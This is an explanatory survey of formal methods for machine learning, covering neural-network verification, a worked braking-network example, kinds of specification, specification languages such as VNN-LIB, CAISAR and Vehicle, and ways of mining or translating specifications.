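# Formal methods for machine learning beyond verification: specification, synthesis, repair and the evidence that they work

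## What can formal methods do for machine learning besides verifying it?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a computer system must do and for reasoning about whether it does it. Chip designers and aircraft software teams have relied on them for decades. In machine learning, where engineers train a model on examples instead of writing out its rules, the best-known use is verification. A program tries to prove that a finished model meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. The same mathematics can also help people write the requirement, train or build a model that meets it, repair a model that doesn't, override bad outputs while the model runs, and choose tests. People who work on these uses share the vocabulary of verification and often its tools, so this section begins with verification.

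### Networks, properties and proofs

A neural network, the kind of model that most of this research concerns, is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats it as a graph in which every node carries out one small operation. A typical node multiplies each incoming value by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero:

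ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The nodes are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the examples. Most work on verification then keeps them fixed, so the network is an ordinary but very long formula. The ReLUs divide this formula into many linear pieces that join at their edges; without them, it would simplify to a single linear expression. Much of the mathematics in this field works on one piece at a time.

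*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. A property is a single requirement. One or more properties make up a formal specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must do. The procedure outputs "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, an input or run on which the property fails.

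A property of a network typically pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. Albarghouthi gives a small example, a function that adds 1 to its input x. The property is that whenever x is at most 0.1, the result is at most 1. The property fails because x = 0.1 is a counterexample, with a result of 1.1.

The environment model E is easy to overlook, but a proof holds only for the environment that E describes. For a network on its own, E may be just a range of allowed inputs, while for a car it has to include the road and the other drivers.

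A verifier is a program that proves a property, finds a counterexample, or gives up. It is sound if every property it reports as proved is true of the model it analysed. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) count soundness as a requirement on every formal method, but they note that network verifiers that are sound in theory typically reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. A property proved for the idealised network may therefore not hold for the network that runs on the hardware.

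### A braking network

Suppose that a car uses a very small network to decide how hard to brake. Its input x is the distance to the obstacle ahead, scaled so that 0 is contact and 1 is the limit of the sensor's range. The network has one ReLU and computes the brake force y in two steps:

h = ReLU(0.8 − 2x)

y = wh + b, with w = 1 and b = 0

The property Φ requires y to be at least 0.5 whenever x is at most 0.3. S is the pair of equations. E is the assumption that x lies between 0 and 1 and, implicitly, that the sensor measures the distance correctly.

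The property fails. For every x up to 0.3, 0.8 − 2x is at least 0.2, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and y = 0.8 − 2x. This is at least 0.5 only when x is at most 0.15. Every distance above 0.15 and up to 0.3 is therefore a counterexample, which means the network brakes too weakly over half of the range the property covers. The worst case is x = 0.3, where y is only 0.2. Tests at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 would all have passed.

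A verifier doesn't depend on that kind of luck. One standard approach is to search for a counterexample, an x between 0 and 0.3 that makes y less than 0.5. The ReLU gives two cases. If it outputs zero because 0.8 − 2x is zero or less, then x is at least 0.4, which is outside the range. If it is active, the problem reduces to a few linear inequalities, and a solver quickly finds a solution such as x = 0.3. If neither case had a solution, the property would hold for all the infinitely many distances in the range.

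Another approach takes less computation and passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. If x lies between 0 and 0.3, then 0.8 − 2x lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and so does y. This is enough to prove a weaker property, such as that y is always at least 0.1. In bigger networks, the calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones because each step can lose some precision. If the calculation fails to prove a property, either the property is false or the calculated ranges were too wide to prove it.

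Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of these states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient on every instance.

### From chips to networks

Formal methods and machine learning both go back to Alan Turing. Albarghouthi recounts that Turing proposed a simple form of neural network in 1948 and, a year later, proved the correctness of a small program that computed factorials, instruction by instruction. Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur turned proofs of that kind into a discipline in the late 1960s. In the 1980s, two pairs of researchers independently invented model checking, which explores every state of a finite model and was especially successful on hardware. Microsoft later used a descendant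 of it to check Windows device drivers.

Urban and Miné present aviation as a standard for machine learning. Revised certification rules for aircraft software took effect in the 2010s and let manufacturers use formal methods as part of their evidence. The analyser Astrée checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms. In the separate task of proving that individual functions meet their contracts, an automatic solver handles 95% of the proof obligations and people handle the rest.

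The first formal verification method for neural networks appeared only in 2010. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Pulina and Tacchella, replaced the network with a simpler approximation, chosen so that if the approximation was safe, the network was too. The network in their case study had only three hidden neurons (nodes between the input and the output), and making the approximation ten times more precise made the problem a hundred times larger.

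When *Reluplex* appeared, existing dedicated tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, so that it could temporarily violate ReLU constraints and split into cases only when necessary. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Among other things, they proved that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The proofs took hours, and in one case more than two days.

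In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the field's annual competition, which tested 13 tools on networks ranging from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. The time limit for each ACAS Xu property was 116 seconds. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

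Verification has therefore become a working technology, but some questions stay open even for small perturbations of small images. Kaulen, one of the competition report's two lead authors, ran the winning tool on 60,000 robustness questions about six networks trained in a way meant to make such proofs possible, and 2,994 were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. Tools can also give wrong results when a sound method is implemented incorrectly. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to produce a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and an early prototype did so 955 times.

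### What a verdict leaves undone

Of the winning tool's 3,164 verdicts, 1,182 were counterexamples, each of which would leave an engineer with a network to fix. This proportion doesn't estimate how often networks fail in practice, because the people who set the problems deliberately included many with counterexamples. In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) complain that certification tools "are of no help in debugging unsafe DNNs" (deep neural networks), and that developers must keep modifying and re-verifying the network until a version passes. In the braking example, the counterexample x = 0.3 shows where the network fails, but not which number to change or how the change would affect braking at other distances.

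Somebody also has to supply the property before the verifier can start. Turing could prove his factorial program correct because "factorial" has a definition, but nobody has defined a cat in terms of pixels. People therefore specify only parts of correct behaviour, most often robustness, which requires that a small change to the input not change the answer. Even for ACAS Xu, which has five numerical inputs and five possible advisories, the standard specification is a list of ten properties that took knowledge of collision avoidance to write and may still miss corner cases. Albarghouthi and other researchers argue that specification is harder than verification. I think the braking example supports this, because a verifier can establish that the network violates the property but not whether 0.3 was the right threshold.

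One use of formal methods besides verification is specification, which covers how to write properties, infer them from data or documents, and check that they mean what their writer intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of agents built on large language models, identifies specification as a bottleneck for such agents. Automatic translation from English into formal notation usually produces well-formed formulas, but much less often ones with the right meaning, and a proof based on a wrong formula gives false assurance.

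Once a property exists, engineers can train a model to it by adding a penalty for violations to the quantity that training minimises. The braking network would then learn from the rule as well as from recorded examples, although a penalty alone guarantees nothing about the result. Synthesis constructs a component from the specification so that it meets the specification by construction; the brake controller might then be a short program instead of a trained network. Repair starts from the network that already exists and changes it until the property holds, ideally with a proof and with little other change. (In the braking network, adjusting w or b alone would be enough.)

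Run-time enforcement leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs. For the brake, one rule would be enough: if x is at most 0.3 and y is below 0.5, set y to 0.5. Engineers can also turn a property into a monitor, a component that watches the running system and reports violations. However, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, cautions that some properties a verifier can prove are not observable in operation. For language-model agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates run-time monitoring as the most mature branch and the only one with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees from monitoring extend only one or a few steps ahead.

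When proof is infeasible, a specification can still steer testing towards inputs that come close to violating it. In the braking example, such testing would soon move away from distances below 0.15, which are safe. Formal explanation uses similar reasoning to identify which inputs or component account for an output or a failure.

### The verified AI programme

Several of these aims appeared together early on, in a paper that Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote in July 2016 and revised in October 2017. They defined "verified AI" as the goal of designing AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. They set out five challenges and proposed a principle for meeting each.

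Seshia and colleagues thought the established approach would not carry over, and their discussion of the environment shows why. An engineer verifying a device driver can let the environment do anything within a few constraints, and the proof then covers every possibility. In rush-hour traffic, a model that permits every behaviour produces so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. They proposed instead to work out which assumptions about the environment are sufficient for the property to hold, and to have the car monitor those assumptions as it drives. They had done this only in simple cases.

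They advised specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving, rather than trying to define a pedestrian. Such a property is easier to specify and need not mention the learned component. To cope with the size and complexity of learned models, they called for simpler abstractions of them and for models that explain their predictions. They also wanted new computational engines that could generate realistic training and test data under formal constraints and answer quantitative questions as well as yes-or-no ones.

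The last challenge was to build systems that are correct by construction. Seshia and colleagues wanted designers to derive the training set, the structure of the model and perhaps its features from the specification, and to combine verification at design time with verification at run time. The paper is an agenda, and most of this work was still to be done when they wrote it. Their plan for designing learned components also depended on solving "the formal specification challenge".

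## What can a specification of a learned model say?

Specifications of neural networks usually cover only parts of correct behaviour. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) collected about ten kinds of property from earlier research, some of which were only implicit there. Depending on the kind, a verifier has to examine one input, several inputs or models together, or everything a system does over time.

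### Rules about one input at a time

Local robustness applies to one fixed input x, such as one photograph. For a classifier f, it requires that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ measures how much the input has changed, and ε is the largest change the property covers. For a network with a numerical output, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) instead allows the output to change by at most a small amount δ. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains that the property is popular because it makes sense for images and text, where describing correct behaviour is usually impractical.

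A robust network can still be wrong. At x = 0.2 the braking network should output at least 0.5, but y = 0.8 − 2x gives only 0.4, so it brakes too weakly. The network is still robust at 0.2 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, because its output stays between 0.3 and 0.5 for every x from 0.15 to 0.25.

Input-output rules, which have the form P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), come closer to the task. A well-known example is Property 3 of ACAS Xu. Each ACAS Xu network scores the five possible advisories, and the lowest score wins. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) lists its exact conditions:

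- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, so the two are almost exactly head-on.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This rules out only one of the five advisories, so a network could satisfy the property and still recommend a bad turn. Property 5, which Katz and colleagues also checked, is stricter because it requires the network to advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Neither property covers an intruder straight ahead at 2,000 feet.

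### Rules that compare runs or models

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, concern two or more runs, and no single run can show a violation. Global robustness, for example, requires similar outputs for any two inputs that are close to each other. A classifier cannot strictly satisfy this, because the label has to change somewhere between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, and two inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a newer variant, confidence-based robustness, that tolerates such changes near the boundary between classes.

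Monotonicity requires the output to move in a known direction. If two loan applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more should not be refused when the other is approved. For the brake, a nearer obstacle should never lead to weaker braking:

x₁ ≤ x₂ ⇒ y₁ ≥ y₂

The braking network satisfies this everywhere, although it fails its main specification.

Fairness has several competing definitions. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, and formally it resembles global robustness. Demographic parity requires the probability of a decision, such as approving a loan, to be the same for every value of a sensitive attribute such as sex. To check this, a verifier needs a probability distribution over applicants, so the specification must include an assumption about who applies. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same if the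 person's sensitive attribute had been different. Checking this takes a causal model of how that attribute affects everything else.

Equivalence compares two models. An engineer who compresses a network to fit on a small chip may want to know that the new version never strays far from the old one. Alberti and colleagues give an example with five inputs, each between 0 and 1:

for every x, −0.125 ≤ f₁(x) − f₂(x) ≤ 0.125

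Here the original network supplies the standard, and nobody has to define the task. (The compressed network may then inherit all of the original's mistakes.)

Seshia and colleagues expected properties of pairs, such as global robustness and monotonicity, to be not much harder to verify than ordinary properties, at least in theory. But when Alberti and colleagues gave their equivalence property to several existing verifiers, all of them timed out.

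### Rules about a whole run

A car's passengers care about the whole drive. Temporal logics therefore add operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic, or STL, applies these to quantities that vary over time, such as distance and speed. Seshia and colleagues use it to specify an automatic emergency braking system, with G standing for "always" and Δ for the minimum safe distance:

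G (car moving ⇒ distance to obstacle > Δ)

An STL formula is true or false of a given run, but it also has a score that measures by how much the run satisfies or violates it. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) sets out the standard way to calculate the score, starting from the smallest parts of the formula:

- A condition such as "distance ≥ 5" scores the margin, which is the distance minus 5.
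- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose the rule is that the distance is always at least 5 metres, and a run has distances of 9, 7 and 6. The margins are 4, 2 and 1, and the score is the smallest of them, 1. If the last distance were 3, its margin and the score would both be −2. If the rule is instead that the distance is *eventually* at least 5, the score is the largest margin, which is 4 for both runs. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) explains that a positive score implies that the run satisfies the rule and a negative score implies that the run violates it. A score of zero is borderline.

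The score also shows how large an error can be without changing the verdict. If each distance in the original run might be wrong by up to half a metre, the true score is still at least 0.5 and the rule holds. If the error could reach 1.5 metres, the true score might be −0.5, so the rule might be broken. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses a lower bound of this kind for systems that may deviate from their planned behaviour within known limits.

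Taking the minimum has drawbacks. Distances of 9, 7, 6 and of 6, 6, 6 get the same score, although the car in the second run stayed near the limit throughout. A formula that combines distance and speed compares metres with kilometres per hour, so the choice of units can decide which condition determines the score. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several alternative measures, including some based on margins in time. Most of this literature confusingly calls the score "robustness", though it is different from the robustness of a classifier.

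The slides *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) present logics such as STL as a way to connect formal methods and machine learning. Formal methods researchers mostly work with yes-or-no requirements, which are easier to combine, while machine learning researchers work with quantities they can optimise. An STL score is such a quantity, so it can also guide training and testing.

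### Nobody can define a pedestrian

The formulas so far all refer to measurable quantities, such as distance or income, but a camera supplies pixels. To require that a network detect every pedestrian, an engineer would need a condition P(x) that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception with simulators, points out that this is circular, because anyone who could extract this information from an image without error would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve.

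A specification can set partial rules for a perception system without defining the objects it must recognise. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a logic for requirements such as "every detected object has a class label". It cites the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Sensors had detected her, but the perception system never settled on one class for her, so the car could not predict her path. A rule that an object must keep its class from one frame to the next would have flagged this, but it would also accept a system that consistently labelled her a bicycle. Partial rules about what pedestrians look like run into what *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls the grounding problem, because a formula that mentions heads and legs needs a definition of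 those in pixels too.

Seshia and colleagues therefore return to the advice of the verified AI programme and specify the whole system, as the braking rule above does. Such a rule also identifies which errors matter. In Seshia's braking example, the network misclassified several images, and one of these errors was of no concern while another was a hazard.

The next step is to work backwards from the system's rule to a requirement on the network. This can succeed when the network is a controller with a few numerical inputs. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, consider a car on a straight road 6 units wide, in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 per time step. The position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. They prove that the car never leaves the road as long as its controller meets one condition. Whenever the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y both lie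 between −3.25 and 3.25,

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

This is a complete requirement on the network that a verifier can check. For perception, the derivation does not produce a complete requirement. Seshia and colleagues used the braking rule to identify which inputs to the image classifier deserved attention, but they describe the result as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

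The approach also relies heavily on the environment model. The model has to limit what other road users do, because no controller can keep its distance from a driver who swerves into it. It also has to describe how a scene turns into pixels, since these determine what the network reports. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that realistic sensors are hard to model. In its case study, TaxiNet, a network that uses camera images to help an aircraft steer along a taxiway, performed very differently in bright and dark conditions. An environment model built only from bright scenes would have missed this. The paper avoids modelling the camera by recording, for each state of the aircraft, how likely the network is to give each output. The analysis then produces a probability of safety, whose accuracy is limited by the data behind those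 likelihoods.

*Generate and Verify* (2020) keeps the images but has a generative model produce them from a description of the scene. A verifier then analyses the generator and the perception network together. Any counterexample it finds is a scene description that engineers can read and that the generator can turn into the image on which perception fails. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. CAMUS has the same limit, because it defines a pedestrian as whatever the simulator renders as one.

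So the environment model must now supply the definition that the network's specification lacks. This is still progress, because engineers can check simulated images against real ones, whereas they cannot check a definition that nobody has written. But the result depends on an empirical claim about the simulator that no verifier can prove.

Requirements on the whole system can also be incomplete. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the braking rule. In the interview study *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), practitioners reported difficulty specifying even the perception system as a whole. One interviewee said their team had high-level metrics for safety, performance and comfort, but that these were "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

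### From metres to network inputs

A similar problem can arise without a camera. The braking network receives a scaled sensor reading, but the driver cares about the true distance in metres. Suppose the sensor has a range of 50 metres and the car must brake with a force of at least 0.5 whenever an obstacle is within 15 metres. Dividing 15 by 50 gives the earlier threshold of x = 0.3.

Now suppose an engineer has corrected the network by raising its bias b from 0 to 0.3, so that y = 1.1 − 2x at these distances. At x = 0.3 the output is exactly 0.5, and it is higher for anything nearer, so a verifier will prove the property. But if the sensor can be wrong by 1 metre, an obstacle at 15 metres may produce a reading of 16, or x = 0.32. The brake force is then only 0.46, so the car violates its requirement even though the proof is correct. The property on the network should have covered every x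 up to 0.32.

Daggitt and colleagues call this kind of problem the embedding gap. More exactly, they mean the lack of a practical method for connecting proofs about a network with proofs about the program around it. They divide the full proof into three parts:

1. The car is safe with any controller that meets requirement Φ, stated in physical units.
2. Any network that meets property Ξ, stated over its scaled inputs and outputs, meets Φ once the program adds the conversions between the two.
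3. The actual network meets Ξ.

In the braking example, the sensor error belongs in part 1, where it changes the requirement from 15 metres to a reading of 16, and the division by 50 belongs in part 2. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks each step, suit part 1, and neural network verifiers suit part 3, but neither handles part 2 well. Verifiers can't reason about arbitrary conversion code, and in a theorem prover someone would have to write out Ξ by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs.

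Conversions can also add meaningless inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question encoded as 0 or 1. Verifiers slow down when they have to handle many separate cases, so people usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to either answer.

### VNN-LIB, CAISAR and Vehicle

Most verifiers read properties from files in the VNN-LIB format, which the annual verification competition uses. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample to look for, so the writer has to negate the property by hand.

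Version 1.0 has no way to refer to more than one network, to values inside a network, or to the conversion from metres. It also can't load a dataset, so a robustness property for a single image takes a couple of thousand lines, though it can be written in one line of mathematics. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds that version 1.0 never had a formal grammar, and that tools ended up reading incompatible variants. Users also can't specify whether the verifier should treat numbers as exact or as rounded by the computer.

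Version 2.0, which Daggitt announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), fixes much of this. A file can now declare several networks and state that two of them are copies of the same model, which global robustness and monotonicity require. It can also constrain values in hidden layers. Declaring numbers as "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues formalised the whole standard in Agda, an interactive theorem prover. The language still has no "for all" or "there exists" of its own, and its variables still stand for a network's inputs, outputs and internal values, so a person or another program has to translate the 15 metres into those terms.

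CAISAR and Vehicle are languages that do this translation. CAISAR, by Alberti and colleagues, lets users write properties that use physical units and refer to several models, and passes them to nine existing tools. It translates these properties by moving part of the specification into the network. For the brake, it would build a larger network whose first operation divides the distance in metres by 50. The verifier would then check a simple property of this larger network. CAISAR can combine two networks joined in sequence into one in the same way.

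The enlarged networks are harder to verify. Alberti and colleagues tried ten ACAS Xu properties, both with the usual scaled numbers and in the original units. The verifier PyRAT settled six of them with scaled numbers but only two in original units, and ran out of time on the rest. nnenum settled all ten with scaled numbers. In original units, it gave the same answer on seven and crashed on three. A third tool reported counterexamples to three properties that should have had none. On a property of two networks in sequence, neither PyRAT nor nnenum finished within an hour.

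Vehicle, by Daggitt and colleagues, translates the property without changing the network. For the car in the crosswind, the user specifies that positions lie between −3.25 and 3.25 and defines the scaling, which maps the range from −4 to 4 onto 0 to 1. Vehicle converts the position bounds to network inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625 and passes two queries to the verifier Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into physical units. If Marabou finds none, Vehicle exports the result to Agda, where the result completes the proof that the car stays on the road. Vehicle also records a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone later retrains the network. It can generate a training penalty from the same specification.

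Daggitt and colleagues write that CAISAR does not solve the embedding gap, while Alberti and colleagues present it as bridging that gap. The two groups seem to be asking for different things. CAISAR lets an engineer state the 15 metres directly, but its published examples cover only the network, whereas Vehicle's example includes a proof about the car. Neither language makes verifiers more powerful. If a Vehicle specification multiplies two unknowns together, or has the form "for every situation there exists an action", the user gets an error message. Daggitt and colleagues call their car example a toy scenario and say that Vehicle is not easily applied to vision or language, because these lack clear criteria of correctness.

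### Systems with no specification to start from

Mike Dodds, of the formal methods company Galois, thinks the lack of such criteria is normal. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025), he argues that for most software, such as a web browser, nobody has a precise and coherent specification, and there is reason to believe nobody could write one. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) are exceptions, and these are the well-known successes of formal verification.

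Dodds's main evidence is the PDF format, which has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. PDF readers try to open as many files as possible, so each one repairs faulty documents in its own way, and two readers may interpret the same file differently. In a large collection of PDFs, most files were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification, but he says the result neither matches what real readers do nor defines what they ought to do. He expects that AI will make proofs much easier to produce, and that people will verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because AI can't tell them what they want from other systems.

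Dodds writes about ordinary software, but his argument applies more strongly to learned models. Engineers often choose machine learning because they can't write down the rules.

Dodds himself concedes that most systems obey some formal specification for some core functionality. He praises the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees only that a program has no memory errors. Property 3 of ACAS Xu is similar. Any network that violates it has a fault that every engineer would recognise, though the property doesn't define good collision avoidance. Monotonicity and equivalence require even less to be specified, since they compare a model with itself or with another model. Dodds's argument therefore counts much less against partial specifications than against complete ones, which hardly anyone attempts for neural networks. It does explain why proofs about learned models cover so little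 of what the models do.

A specification need not exist at the start. Brooker (2025), a software engineer, describes specifications as loops, which people work out in conversation while they build and only sometimes make partly formal. Language models can now join that conversation, but they may not contribute the parts that matter most. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, an essay by the formal methods writer Hillel Wayne, reports that they tend to produce obvious properties and miss subtle ones, such as those that fail only when several steps happen in an unlucky order.

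## Where do specifications come from, and how are they checked?

Experts wrote most of the properties described so far. Their time is scarce, and many systems have no precise specification. Researchers have therefore tried to derive specifications from the trained network itself, from records of a system behaving well or badly, and from requirements that already exist in English.

### Mining a trained network

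A ReLU neuron is on when its output is positive and off when it is zero. Inputs that a network treats alike tend to switch on the same neurons, so a pattern of on and off neurons can serve as the condition of a rule. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) derived rules of this kind and proved them with a verifier.

Their worked example is a network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons:

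a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(0.1b − 0.5a)

The network chooses class 1 when c is greater than d. The method starts from one input that gets this answer, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which switches a and c on and leaves b and d off. It then removes neurons from the pattern, beginning with the last layer, and asks the verifier each time whether the remaining pattern still guarantees class 1. Here c and d can go, but a and b have to stay. Since a is on exactly when x₁ − x₂ is positive, and b is off exactly when x₁ + x₂ is zero or less, the result is a property of the inputs:

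x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 ⇒ class 1

A rule that grows from a single input may cover few others. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each rule covered between 1 and 3,904 of the 60,000 training images. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also tried deriving rules from many inputs at once. They recorded which neurons in one layer each input switched on, trained a decision tree to predict the network's output from this record, and treated each path through the tree as a candidate rule. On one ACAS Xu network, a single pattern for "clear of conflict" covered about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs, although they had to narrow it twice before the verifier could prove it. These counts come from the data the researchers mined, so they don't show how many new inputs the rules would cover.

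In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) built specifications from patterns of neuron activity and measured how many unseen images fitted them. For each digit, they ran all its training images through a network and counted how often each neuron was on. The digit's pattern required a neuron to be on if it was on for at least 99% of the images, and off if it was on for at most 1%. They ignored the other neurons. The verifier Marabou then proved that the network classifies every possible input that fits the pattern for 1 as a 1. That pattern fitted 959 of 1,135 unseen images of a 1 (84%), the highest share for any digit. Across all ten digits, 78% of the unseen images fitted the pattern for their own digit.

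Ordinary robustness properties do much worse by this measure. Two images of the same digit usually differ by far more than the small changes a verifier can handle, so proofs about the regions around training images covered none of the unseen images.

The choice of threshold is a compromise between covering more unseen images and having a pattern that can be proved. When Geng and colleagues kept only neurons that behaved the same way on every training image of a 1, the shorter pattern fitted 99% of the unseen 1s, but Marabou found counterexamples. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed neurons one at a time for as long as the proof still succeeded. For the three digits they describe in most detail, coverage of unseen images rose from 70–75% to 97–99%. This took more than 700 calls to the verifier per digit, while a randomised version needed about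 30 and covered about 93%. VGG-19, a well-known image classifier, was too large for the verifier, so its patterns remain unproved.

A proved pattern shows what the network does, which may not be what it should do. The braking network should output at least 0.5 whenever x is at most 0.3. Starting from x = 0.1, the method of Gopinath and colleagues would find that the network brakes hard enough whenever x is at most 0.15. This is provable, but it leaves out the distances above 0.15 and up to 0.3, where the network brakes too weakly. In one of their own examples, the network classifies an image of a 1 as a 2, and the mined rule describes a region of images that it classifies as a 2. They suggest using such rules to debug the network, but this rule, used as a specification, would require the network to make the mistake.

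*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) proposes mining specifications from a reference algorithm for the same task instead. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and engineers can compare them with what they know about the task. Any errors in the reference algorithm would still carry over into the specifications.

Mined patterns are safer as intermediate steps in proving a property that came from somewhere else. Gopinath and colleagues proved that an ACAS Xu network reports "clear of conflict" for every input in a certain region by separately proving that every input in the region fits a mined pattern and that the pattern guarantees this advisory. This took 7 minutes, compared with 31 for a direct proof. A badly chosen pattern would only have made the proof fail.

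### Learning rules from good and bad runs

Another source is a set of recorded runs, or traces, that someone has sorted into good and bad. The task is to find a temporal formula that is true of every good run and false of every bad one. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, present a tool for this called GR1Mine. It learns formulas with a fixed outline: if the environment keeps certain assumptions, the system keeps certain guarantees. Each assumption or guarantee says that something holds at the start, holds always, or keeps recurring forever. The search works as follows:

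1. Start with one assumption and one guarantee, each about a single fact, such as "the brake is on".
2. Require that every good run that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee, and that every bad run meets the assumption but breaks the guarantee.
3. Give these requirements to a SAT solver, a program that finds a way to make a set of logical conditions true or proves that there is none. If it finds one, that is the learned formula.
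4. If there is none, try more assumptions and guarantees, and then allow combinations of facts, such as "the obstacle is far or the brake is on". Keep what the solver learned from earlier failures, so that it does not repeat work.

The search stops at the first formula that fits, which may be too simple. Suppose an obstacle alternates between near and far forever. In the good run the car brakes whenever the obstacle is near, and in the bad run it never brakes. The first round can return "if the obstacle keeps coming near, the car keeps braking". This formula separates the two runs, but it would also accept a car that brakes only when the obstacle is far. The search stops before it reaches the intended rule, "always, if the obstacle is near, brake", because that rule combines two facts. To get the search that far, someone would have to supply a bad run in which the car brakes at the wrong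 moments.

Kouteili and colleagues tested GR1Mine on 60 published specifications of hardware components. For each, they generated 20 good and 20 bad six-step runs and set a three-minute time limit. In all 60 cases, GR1Mine found a formula that separated the good runs from the bad and that some controller could satisfy. ATLAS, an earlier tool, found a separating formula in 33 cases, or in 22 when restricted to an outline similar to GR1Mine's. On 60 specifications that did not have GR1Mine's outline, GR1Mine succeeded in 38 cases. These figures do not show how often the learned formula meant the same as the original.

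Demonstrations by a skilled driver or operator are harder to learn from because they usually contain only good runs. A formula that permits everything is true of all these runs, so the learner needs another criterion for choosing a stricter one.

### Translating English with language models

Many requirements already exist in ordinary language. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates such requirements into temporal logic and tests this on Virginia's driving code, whose rules have nested conditions and refer to one another. *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most earlier work used logics without numbers. Signal temporal logic includes them, so a translation into it must also get thresholds, physical units and times right.

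*LTLGuard* (2026) tested small language models on translation into linear temporal logic, which has no numbers. On its own, Mistral-7B wrote a well-formed formula 10% of the time and a correct one 7%. With a grammar that blocked malformed output, relevant examples and other aids, 93% of its formulas were well formed, but only 39% were correct.

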